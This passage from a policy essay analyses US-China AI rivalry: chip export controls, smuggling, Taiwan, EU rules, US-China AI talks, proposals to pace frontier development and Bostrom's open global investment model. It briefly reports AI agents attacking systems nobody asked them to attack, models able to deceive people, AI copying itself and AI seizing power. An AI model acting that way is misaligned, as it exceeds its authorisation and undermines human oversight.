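Restrictions on chip sales help Chinese chipmakers, while restrictions on chipmaking machines hurt them. A Chinese AI company that cannot buy from Nvidia turns to Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the main domestic alternative, but Chinese factories struggle to make enough of those chips without EUV machines. A government that wanted only to delay China's chip industry would do best to sell chips and withhold machines. The United States withholds both, but it acted slowly on older machines. Chinese factories bought so many before the rules tightened that China accounted for about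 two-fifths of ASML's machine sales in 2024.

The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the controls bought time but also pushed Chinese companies to develop their own hardware and get more from each chip. Tao reports that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, increased its monthly capacity by about 10 per cent in the year to September 2026. That figure covers all kinds of chips, most of them unrelated to AI. Tao also reports that Huawei and Cambricon chips can already handle much of the work of running finished models. An analyst whom Tao quotes says the most advanced lithography machines are still a bottleneck.

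Nvidia still produces far more computing power than Huawei. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumes that Huawei could make 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and four million in 2027, estimates it calls very generous. Even so, Huawei's output would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia is also making more and better chips. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, points out that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly named limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint.

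The United States is reducing its dependence on China too. In July 2025 the Defense Department became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the country's main rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. MP plans to open a new magnet factory in 2028. In February 2026 the government announced a stockpile of critical minerals worth about $12 billion. China's leverage will weaken as these projects mature. Chinese officials know this, so they have some reason to use their leverage before then.

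### Smuggled chips

Part of China's chip supply comes from trade that the controls forbid. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling, that would be about 750,000 to a million chips. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip industry, and much of their evidence is private.

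Nanos and colleagues draw their public evidence from customs records. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Part of the mismatch arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell. But the units arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server. Nanos and colleagues value this trade at at least $11 billion in 2026.

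Smuggling gives China compute without giving the United States leverage, because a government cannot threaten to stop sales that it has already banned. It also makes the controls harder to judge. If Chinese models do well, the controls may have failed to block the chips, or Chinese developers may have learned to manage without them.

### Whether to sell

Rhodium Group describes two American camps that disagree about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls believe it could soon give the leading country a decisive advantage. They also argue that the United States can take the time to be careful only if China slows down too, and Dario Amodei's proposal to pace frontier development depends on that condition. Jensen Huang and others see self-improvement as a continuation of ordinary progress. They argue that tighter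 controls would push China to build its own industry sooner and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American compute.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports the first argument only if controls widen the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. In the model, when rivals know each other's capabilities, the leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity. In an invented case, a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4 allow a safety level of 0.5. If controls doubled the lead and raised enmity to 0.6, safety could rise to 0.67. If they increased the lead only to 0.25, with the same rise in enmity, safety would fall to 0.42.

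A company might also spend the extra time competing with other American companies, since a lead over China does not give OpenAI a lead over Anthropic. In the moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues, a pause appeals least to the country that is behind, so controls that left China further behind could make it less willing to join a pause.

The case for selling depends on what kind of access China gets. After selling a chip, the supplier can threaten only to withhold future ones, and the buyer can stockpile in the meantime. Renting out computing power gives the supplier more leverage, because it can end the service at any time. That would also give a Chinese developer good reason not to train its most important models on a rival's machines.

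### Rhodium's scenarios

Rhodium Group projects the compute gap under both policies, measured as the ratio of total AI compute installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese firms. In the transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the strict scenario, the government enforces its limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

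| Scenario | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese production | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x (the peak) | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

The results for 2030 differ so much because both Chinese firms' access to American compute and China's chip production vary. If the United States has 100 units of compute in 2030 under either policy, an assumption Rhodium may not share, China would have about 6 units under strict enforcement with weak chip production, and 20 with strong production. Under the transactional policy, it would have 20 with weak production and 33 with strong. Strong production adds about 14 units under either policy, and access to American compute adds about the same. The ratio of American to Chinese compute varies more under strict enforcement because the 14 units are added to a much smaller total.

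Rhodium's figures can also be used to test Huang's argument. If China succeeded in scaling up its chip industry solely because of strict controls, and would have failed under the transactional policy, the gap in 2030 would be 5x under either policy. If controls had a smaller effect on Chinese production, the United States would be further ahead in 2030 under strict controls than under the transactional policy. Strict controls would also leave it further ahead in 2027, whatever their effect on Chinese production. So on Rhodium's figures, continued access cannot be defended as a way to preserve the American lead this decade. Its supporters would have to argue that leverage or calmer relations are worth a smaller lead, or that a self-sufficient China would become a stronger competitor after 2030.

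Other estimates vary even more. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any. If it approved exports of the B30A, a less powerful version of Nvidia's newer design, the ratio would fall below 4. These figures count compute obtained in one year, while Rhodium's count everything installed, so a change in policy affects them faster.

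A lead in compute also doesn't produce an equally large lead in AI. Chinese developers have kept their models within months of American ones with a fraction of the hardware, partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Recursive self-improvement might make hardware matter more, since a country with twelve times the compute could run many more AI systems as researchers. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether this forecast is right.

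Rhodium Group itself expects neither scenario. It thinks fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives on Trump will keep the United States from committing fully to either policy. China would continue towards self-reliance anyway. In that case, mutual dependence would have moderated American policy without giving China a reason to stay dependent.

### Does Taiwan's chip industry deter an attack?

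The journalist Craig Addison popularised the idea of a "silicon shield" in a 2001 book of that name. According to this idea, Taiwan's chip factories protect the island because China would not risk losing their products and the United States would fight to keep them. Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used the phrase in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021.

Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about 10 per cent of world output in the first year, with China losing nearly 17 per cent of its output and the United States 7 per cent. Much of the loss would come from the missing chips. But China has refrained from invading Taiwan since 1949, and TSMC did not exist until 1987, so something else must explain most of that peace. Chinese military exercises around the island have grown since 2022, even as its chips have become more valuable. Taiwan's chip industry may deter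 an invasion, but it has not prevented intimidation.

American controls have given China less reason to spare Taiwan's chip factories, because it cannot buy their best chips. China still buys large quantities of ordinary chips from Taiwan, but the November rule gives Chinese designers fewer ways to use TSMC's advanced factories. The American lead in compute depends on a steady supply of chips from Taiwan. If a war stopped that supply, American companies would keep the chips they had but could add few new ones, while Chinese factories could go on producing, provided that they survived and could still get materials. China would therefore gain more from an attack, relative to the United States, as its own chip industry grows.

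Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in *Broken Nest* (2021) that Taiwan should threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. The threat would deter a government that wanted to capture the factories, but not one that wanted to deprive the United States of them, because Taiwan might then destroy them itself.

Moving chip production out of Taiwan mainly changes how much the United States depends on the island. TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona, and in January 2026 Lutnick spoke of bringing 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Once American companies could get enough advanced chips at home, the United States would lose less if China took Taiwan, and Chinese leaders might expect it to stay out of a war. However, the United States has other reasons to defend Taiwan. In 1996, when few Americans had heard of TSMC, it sent aircraft carriers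 to the waters near the island.

The move would also make an attack on Taiwan a less effective way to cripple American AI. Which effect matters more depends on China's motive. Factories in Arizona make an attack more tempting if China wants the island for national reasons and fears American intervention, but less useful if China fears losing the AI race.

The change will be slow, because Taiwan's government has tried to keep the newest manufacturing processes at home and most of the factories are still there. During those years, China would have a reason to delay any move against Taiwan, because American interest in defending the island might decline. But each year of delay would also give the United States more chips from Taiwan and more factories that a war there could not reach.

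## Whether economic ties lead to common rules for AI

The second half of the claim is that countries with a stake in one another's AI industries will come to share interests, safety standards or rules. Companies might adopt a foreign market's rules to sell there. Governments might require another country to meet conditions before it can get chips or investment. Or trade might bring officials and scientists together often enough for them to reach agreement.

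An economic tie causes a safety rule only if the rule would be weaker or absent without the tie, so similar rules in two countries do not show that trade produced them. The best evidence would be a company testing its models after a licence or contract made something valuable conditional on the tests. Researchers could also compare companies that understand the dangers equally well but have different economic ties. Suppose that before the European Union enforced its AI law, 20 per cent of Chinese developers published tests for dangerous capabilities, both among those selling in Europe and among the rest. If the share then rose to 60 per cent among those selling in Europe and 40 per cent among the rest, access to the European market would explain about half of the sellers' 40-point increase.

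### Selling in Europe

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that puts an AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

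The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies spread European rules by following them everywhere. She argues that this happens when making a separate product for Europe would cost too much. A requirement to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon fits this pattern, because the developer tests the model once and the result holds in every country. Requirements for age checks and content filters do not fit it, because a company can switch these features on in Europe alone.

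Two companies responded differently to earlier disputes over European data protection law. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It returned about four weeks later with an age check for new Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI clearly changed its conduct to keep access to the market, but mostly for Europeans. In 2024 Meta instead kept its new image-reading models out of the EU.

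The AI Act's effect on safety is harder to see. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply with the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, and no leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies on severe risks before the Act became law. The Act may have made those policies harder to abandon under competitive pressure, but outsiders cannot easily check, because companies send their detailed risk reports to the Commission in confidence.

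European rules also barely constrain the parts of AI development that matter most in a race. The Act exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes, and it largely exempts models that a company uses only inside its own laboratory, such as one that helps build its successor. A developer can also release a model elsewhere before releasing it in Europe. If the developer earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe, delaying the model everywhere costs about five times as much as delaying it only in Europe. A delay only in Europe would give Europeans a better-tested model, but it would not slow the race between laboratories.

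### Conditions on chips for the Gulf

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), under a security agreement that the American and Emirati governments supported. G42 had been selling its Chinese investments, and it agreed to remove Chinese equipment, including Huawei's, from its operations. The deal is strong evidence that an economic tie can change a company's conduct. But it brought the UAE closer to American policy by loosening the UAE's ties with China, so it did nothing to bring the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, closer together.

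In May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a much larger project, a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Press reports described a plan to supply up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The UAE promised to align its national security rules with American ones and to keep the chips from reaching other countries. In November, the US Commerce Department approved sales to G42 of up to 35,000 chips, about a third of its planned share for one year, and required security measures and reports in return. Selling chips in instalments gives the buyer a reason to keep its promises, at least until it has all the chips it needs.

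The published terms cover who may use the chips and how to prevent theft. They do not require G42 to test its models' capabilities, although the United States could have asked for that. The main conditions on the H200 sales to China, a share of the revenue and a limit on quantity, did not concern model safety either. American officials have so far used access to chips mainly to obtain security and money.

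In February 2025, G42 published a safety framework that applies closer scrutiny to models that cross set capability thresholds. It and 15 other companies had promised such frameworks at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. G42 met the deadline, while Zhipu, a Chinese developer that the United States put on its trade blacklist in January 2025, missed it. One would expect this if the hope of buying American chips gave G42 a reason to look trustworthy. But among companies that could already buy the chips, OpenAI and Google DeepMind met the deadline and the French company Mistral did not. Access to chips may have influenced G42, but it cannot explain the overall pattern of which companies met the deadline.

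### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Within three weeks, the United States had placed new restrictions on chip exports to China, and China had done the same for mineral exports to the United States. The two countries were therefore able to reach a narrow agreement on AI while their trade relations were getting worse.

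In 2026 AI became part of a broader negotiation between the US and China, led on the American side by the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The two teams discussed it in September during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A few days later Xi visited Washington, and the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but the announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls it artificial intelligence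 throughout.

The leaders' trade commitments in Washington were more specific than those on AI. They extended the trade truce by two months and continued work on lower tariffs for about $30 billion of goods, and the White House said China would buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The contrast shows that bargaining over trade had reached a more detailed stage. It does not prove that trade took time away from AI, because officials can count coal and tariffs more easily than they can define an AI incident.

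Bessent said on 11 November that the US-China AI dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Eight days later, Trump and Xi reached an understanding in Shenzhen on human involvement in military AI. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying both that the understanding covers "any military decisions" and that it covers "major" military actions. The second description would exclude many drone strikes. The leaders also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

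They still disagreed sharply on anything broader. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same gathering Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. Bessent said that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

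Trade bargaining probably helped the talks by giving senior officials a reason to keep meeting. The agreement in Shenzhen came three days after the United States restricted Chinese access to rented compute, and before the two sides had settled their tariff cuts, so it did not depend on every trade dispute going well. But growing fear of AI could also explain the progress. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributes AI's place at the top of the September agenda to concern about catastrophic risks. AI became much more capable and trade bargaining became much more intense between the talks in Geneva and those in Washington, so the record cannot show how much fear of AI and trade bargaining each contributed.

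The United States and the Soviet Union traded little during the Cold War, but they set up a hotline in 1963 because they had come close to nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis the year before. In 1972 they agreed on rules for how their naval ships should signal and keep their distance when they met. The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents has no such rules yet. Fear was enough to produce both Cold War agreements, so the existence of an AI channel is weak evidence about the effect of trade.

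Combining safety with other subjects also creates a risk that either side will suspend safety talks over an unrelated dispute. China suspended talks on climate change and cancelled several military meetings in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. It halted talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. Because Bessent handles both tariffs and AI, a collapse of the trade truce in January could also interrupt the AI dialogue.

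### Why national frameworks name similar dangers

Despite these disputes, governments and companies in rival countries have produced similar lists of severe risks. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds that four concerns recur in American, Chinese, European, Emirati and other policies: cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. The European code of practice names nearly the same four. G42's framework is narrower and at first set thresholds only for biological threats and cyberattacks.

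GCSP also sees agreement on which models need special attention, since South Korean, Chinese and proposed American rules all set a threshold near 10²⁶ training calculations. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ is ten times lower, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations would face the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but fall well below the other thresholds.

The policies differ more in what they require, so governments that fear the same accident can still disagree about whether companies must do anything to prevent it. Under an American executive order of June 2026, the government asks developers for up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release, but they can decline. The EU's duties are compulsory. China's main framework, written by a cybersecurity standards committee, is guidance. New York's law sets a deadline of about 72 hours for reporting serious incidents, while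 China's frameworks call for rapid reporting.

Trade is a poor explanation for the similarity between governments' lists of AI dangers. Trade between the United States and China has fallen by more than a fifth since 2024, yet their lists have stayed similar. If trade drove agreement, it would probably appear first in the rules that affect most sales, such as those on privacy and data, but the three largest markets remain far apart on those rules. Governments agree most about disasters that would hurt all of them.

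They also did not draw up these lists independently. In November 2023 the United States, China, the EU, the UAE and others signed the Bletchley Declaration, which named cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation and loss of control as concerns. Researchers read the same papers, and companies copy the structure of one another's frameworks. A group of Western and Chinese scientists has met regularly since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, the group proposed "red lines" that included AI copying itself without permission and helping to build weapons. Contact between experts therefore seems to spread ideas about safety, but these experts did not need a trade deal to meet.

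How far such contact can go depends on the subject. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, examines whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It finds that research on verification (ways to check that another country is keeping an agreement) and shared safety protocols may be suitable. Testing models for dangerous knowledge is a harder case. To judge whether a model can help design a pathogen, testers need to know what good advice would look like, and neither government would want to share that knowledge with the other. The two countries could more safely agree on when to test and how to report the results.

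### Can the United States slow down alone?

In July 2026, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. It attracted more than 1,200 signatures (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and they did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

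Economic ties within the United States add to the pressure against slowing AI development. Roughly 40 per cent of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so many American households would lose money if development slowed. Foreign shareholders would too, so although wider foreign ownership might weaken the rivalry between countries, it might also strengthen opposition to a slowdown.

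In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), goes further than the employees and calls for a slower pace now. He gives two reasons: AI has begun to speed up work on its own successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now study alignment in models capable enough to deceive people. Under his plan, Anthropic would first let outside evaluators work inside the company. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

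*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes American legislation that would include risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits on AI that builds its own successors. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. If Chinese models trail by eight months, as CAISI estimated in April, and Chinese developers keep up their pace, two waits of 90 days would use up six months of the American lead, and a third would put China ahead. Amodei therefore wants to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", so that slower Chinese progress gives American developers time to be cautious.

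Chhabra (2025), also at Anthropic, made a similar case for controls in testimony to the US Senate, calling access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor that the United States can control in keeping China from closing the gap. Controls do not need China's agreement, which is their main attraction for people who doubt that China would keep one. But the argument depends on the United States using the time it gains to work on safety, and so far no law obliges American companies to do that.

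Critics reply that denying chips to China makes an agreement harder to reach. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) quotes Chinese experts who see both sides of the American debate over slowing AI as attempts to contain China. A state newspaper has its own reasons to publish that view, but Chinese officials who held it would have little reason to trust an American offer of restraint. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage.

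In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that rivals have the most reason to stop racing when their AI is equally good. They suppose that a country whose AI is 5 per cent better captures an extra 5 per cent of world output, while one whose AI is 10 per cent better captures an extra 20 per cent. The first 5 per cent lead is then worth 5 percentage points of output and the next 5 per cent is worth 15, so a country already 5 per cent ahead gains three times as much from the same progress. Controls that widen the American lead would therefore also give the United States more reason to keep racing.

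Armstrong and colleagues' model seems to support the opposite conclusion, because rivals who know they are nearly level take the greatest risks. Both arguments can be true, since a close race is more dangerous if it goes ahead but also gives both sides more reason to cancel it. Which effect matters more depends on whether the two sides can reach an agreement and check that it is kept. Goldstein and Salib propose a laboratory run jointly by the United States and China, with equal control and equal shares of the tax revenue. It would stay at the frontier so that neither country had to fear that the other had a secret lead. As a precedent for openness between rivals, they cite New START, a treaty under which American and Russian inspectors checked each other's nuclear weapons. But Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

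Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks an agreement with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could work without trust, because each side needs only enough confidence that the other is also constrained. On this view, verification is more urgent than friendlier relations. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends using the new dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and share research. Either step would give the two governments something to verify later.

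Economic pressure could also be part of the bargain. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to sharply restrict trade to win a deal that restrains both countries. The threat gives China a reason to agree only if agreeing would end the pressure. Under Amodei's plan, the export controls stay in place while the two countries coordinate, so China could not earn better access to chips by making its AI safer. Salib's approach would come closest to showing that an economic tie can produce a safety rule, because the two governments would have to write down what each gave in exchange. The threat would also give China another reason to make its own chips before the United States could carry it out.

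## Proposals to give other countries a stake in advanced AI

A country that leads in AI could offer its rivals a share of the gains instead of threatening to cut off their trade. It could let them buy into its AI companies, give them money or access to its models, form a consortium with other governments, or build the most advanced AI together with its main rival. Any of these might make losing the AI race more acceptable to another country, if the share were large enough and that country trusted the winner to deliver it. Sharing can also put a dangerous technology in more hands.

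### How open global investment would work

Bostrom uses the term "open global investment" for a system he considers close to the present one, in which companies develop AGI, their home government regulates them, and investors anywhere can buy their shares. In the fullest version, governments back a single American company, which he calls AGI Corp, and encourage even strategic rivals to invest. One country might own up to, as an illustrative figure, 20 per cent of it. In another version, several companies continue to compete.

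All shares would earn profits, but some would carry more votes. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares have one vote each, while shares in two other classes have 10 and 1,000. Anyone could buy ordinary shares, but the other classes might go only to citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI. The extra votes would then reward countries for accepting safety rules. He adds that the United States might also offer them to countries that joined its restrictions on chip exports.

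A country with a large stake could still have little influence over the company. Suppose that 90 per cent of AGI Corp's shares carried one vote each, 9 per cent carried ten and 1 per cent carried 1,000. A country that owned a fifth of the company through one-vote shares would have less than 2 per cent of the votes.

The American government could block a product it considered unsafe, or stop development until the company met certain standards. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or make foreigners sell their shares. The company could also refuse to build a system, so a dangerous one would need approval from both the company and the government.

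Bostrom suggests several ways to make that promise believable. The company could place data centres and intellectual property abroad, so that the United States could not seize everything at once. Foreign governments might hold cryptographic keys and use them to send regular approval messages to the company's American data centres. If 15 governments held keys and the centres needed ten messages to keep running, any six could shut them down by withholding theirs. The United States seems very unlikely to accept this for a technology its armed forces relied on.

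Bostrom gives three reasons for preferring this model. It relies on property law, which courts have tested for centuries, whereas a new international body would have no track record. Wide ownership would give influential people in many countries a reason to protect the company, offer rivals an alternative to hostility, and spread the gains. The model is also achievable if AGI arrives soon, because it requires little of the companies and investors who already dominate the industry.

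To support the first reason, he compares property rights with treaties. The American constitution requires the government to compensate owners whose property it takes, and foreigners can sue. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law. During the Second World War, the United States promised Britain that their cooperation on atomic energy would continue after the war, but in 1946 Congress cut Britain off from the technology the two countries had developed together.

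The weak point of foreign shareholding is that a government can freeze foreign property without taking it. The owner keeps the title but cannot sell the asset or collect the income. Bostrom acknowledges that the United States has done this under emergency laws. The United States and its allies have also kept about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves frozen since 2022. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that one of these laws does not authorize tariffs, but the law still allows a president to freeze foreign assets. China would be most likely to lose its dividends in a crisis with the United States, which is when the shares are supposed to restrain it.

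### Is worldwide shareholding more equal?

Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to compare his model with an AGI project owned by the American government. This measure of inequality runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. He estimates that world stock ownership has a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92. An American national project would have a coefficient of about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake, because Americans make up about 4.2 per cent of the world's population. If a fraction *p* of the world's people share something equally and the rest have none of it, the coefficient is 1 − *p*.

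The coefficient does not show where the owners live. It would be 0.91 if 9 per cent of the world's people owned everything in equal shares, whether they were spread over a hundred countries or all lived in the United States and its closest allies. For an AI race, it matters a great deal whether any of them live in China. The comparison also assumes that people would own AGI companies in the same proportions as they own shares in general, but founders and early backers usually hold much of a young company. It is also more about who would receive the money than who would control the companies.

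Bostrom argues that taxes make his model more equal, because governments would spend part of the profits on their citizens. But tax on the company's profits would go mainly to the country where it is based. After federal tax at 21 per cent, a country that owned 20 per cent of an American company would have a claim on 15.8 per cent of its pre-tax profits. That is already below the 18.75 per cent that kept a state from racing in the invented example of a shared prize.

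### Would rivals stop racing?

Bostrom claims only that foreign shareholding might reduce the urgency or scale of a rival's AI project, and might tip the rival towards abandoning it if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous. He does not expect shareholding at its present level to make America's rivals abandon their projects. They might continue even if they owned large stakes and trusted the United States to respect their ownership, because the American government could still refuse to sell them the most capable AI.

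He defends the model by arguing that a rival would have even more reason to race against alternatives such as an American Manhattan Project, in which it could own nothing. This is a good argument against nationalising AI companies, but it is less useful for judging how much would change if the United States only made its present system more open to foreign investors.

In the fullest version of the proposal, governments might restrict competitors' access to advanced chips to give AGI Corp a big lead. This could make matters worse, because the country inviting China to buy shares would also be trying to hold back China's AI industry. If Chinese leaders already see American chips as a trap, they may see the shares as one too.

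Shares are also easy to sell. A government that had decided to race could sell its holding first, and the shares would no longer restrain it. Selling a fifth of a huge company would take time and push down the price, which might at least warn others. Requiring foreign governments to hold their shares for several years would restrain them more, but it would also leave them more exposed to having the shares frozen.

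On the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation, argued that Bostrom's model would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors who had made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replied that society should be reluctant to confiscate gains made under existing rules, but that governments could tax them more heavily, for instance by adding ten percentage points to the rate on gains above $1 trillion. Dai's objection matters for racing as well as fairness, because a bigger reward for the winning company gives every company more reason to hurry.

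Another reader pointed out that China, the most likely home for a leading AGI company outside the United States, gives investors weaker legal protection. Bostrom answered that this makes a Chinese version of the proposal less likely but no less desirable. The United States might therefore never hold a comparable stake in Chinese AI. Judging by the moratorium model, such a stake matters less than a Chinese stake in American AI while China is behind.

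A third objection was that the proposal mostly describes what is already happening and would not stop an AI, or the company that owned it, from seizing power. Bostrom replied that every way of organising AGI development faces this danger, and that his at least lets either the company or the government say no.

### Who owns American AI companies now

Foreign investors already own substantial stakes in American AI companies, but the largest investors come from countries on good terms with the United States. Japan's SoftBank owned about 11 per cent of OpenAI at the end of 2025. MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. In a leaked 2025 memo, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that accepting Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators, but that the company would find it harder to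 stay at the frontier without it. He wanted the investors to receive a financial return but no influence.

As Bostrom noted in 2025, investors in other countries, including countries unfriendly to the United States, can get a small indirect stake in AI laboratories by buying shares in listed companies that have invested in them, such as SoftBank. Someone who owned 1 per cent of SoftBank would in effect own about 0.11 per cent of OpenAI.

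The United States and China both restrict investment between them. In February 2025 Trump told American officials to limit Chinese investment in strategic technology. They can block foreign purchases that bring control, a board seat or access to technical secrets, but small purchases of listed shares bring none of these and usually escape review. China's capital controls, however, let individuals exchange only $50,000 a year and do not let them spend it directly on foreign shares. American limits on investing in Chinese AI also exempt listed shares, which has mattered more since the developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. That month China began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders.

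Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 brought one leading laboratory closer to Bostrom's model. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the public offering was worth about $81 billion before the sale of some extra shares, and that seven companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Six were American. The seventh, TSMC Partners, belongs to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, so a company at the centre of the dispute over Taiwan now has a direct stake in an American laboratory.

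Anyone who can trade on the Nasdaq exchange can now share in Anthropic's profits, though not in its control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the general vote, and all the ordinary shares together have the other 49.9 per cent. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company according to Zinner, hold shares with no general vote. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose their own successors, elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' share is enough to elect the other three. Anthropic warned in its filing that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

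Bostrom hoped that votes would give foreign investors some say in how a company develops AI and which products it sells. Anthropic's ordinary shareholders have almost no say. This may be good for safety, because investors with real power might press the company to move faster. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years in public asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. But the arrangement would do little to reassure a rival government. One of Anthropic's four current trustees runs the Center for a New American Security, which wants Washington to keep American technology from aiding Chinese AI, and another advises the American government on national security.

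A stake large enough to matter would also be very expensive. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares make up about 5 per cent of Anthropic, so at the offer price of $83 a share the company was worth about $1.4 trillion. A fifth would have cost about $280 billion, more than three times the value of the public offering. Since nobody knows which company will reach AGI first, a country that wanted a fifth of the winner's profits would have to buy a fifth of every leading company. Small holdings might still change their owners' views, as Jha and Shayo found among Israeli voters, but they would not give a government much to lose.

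### Benefit sharing

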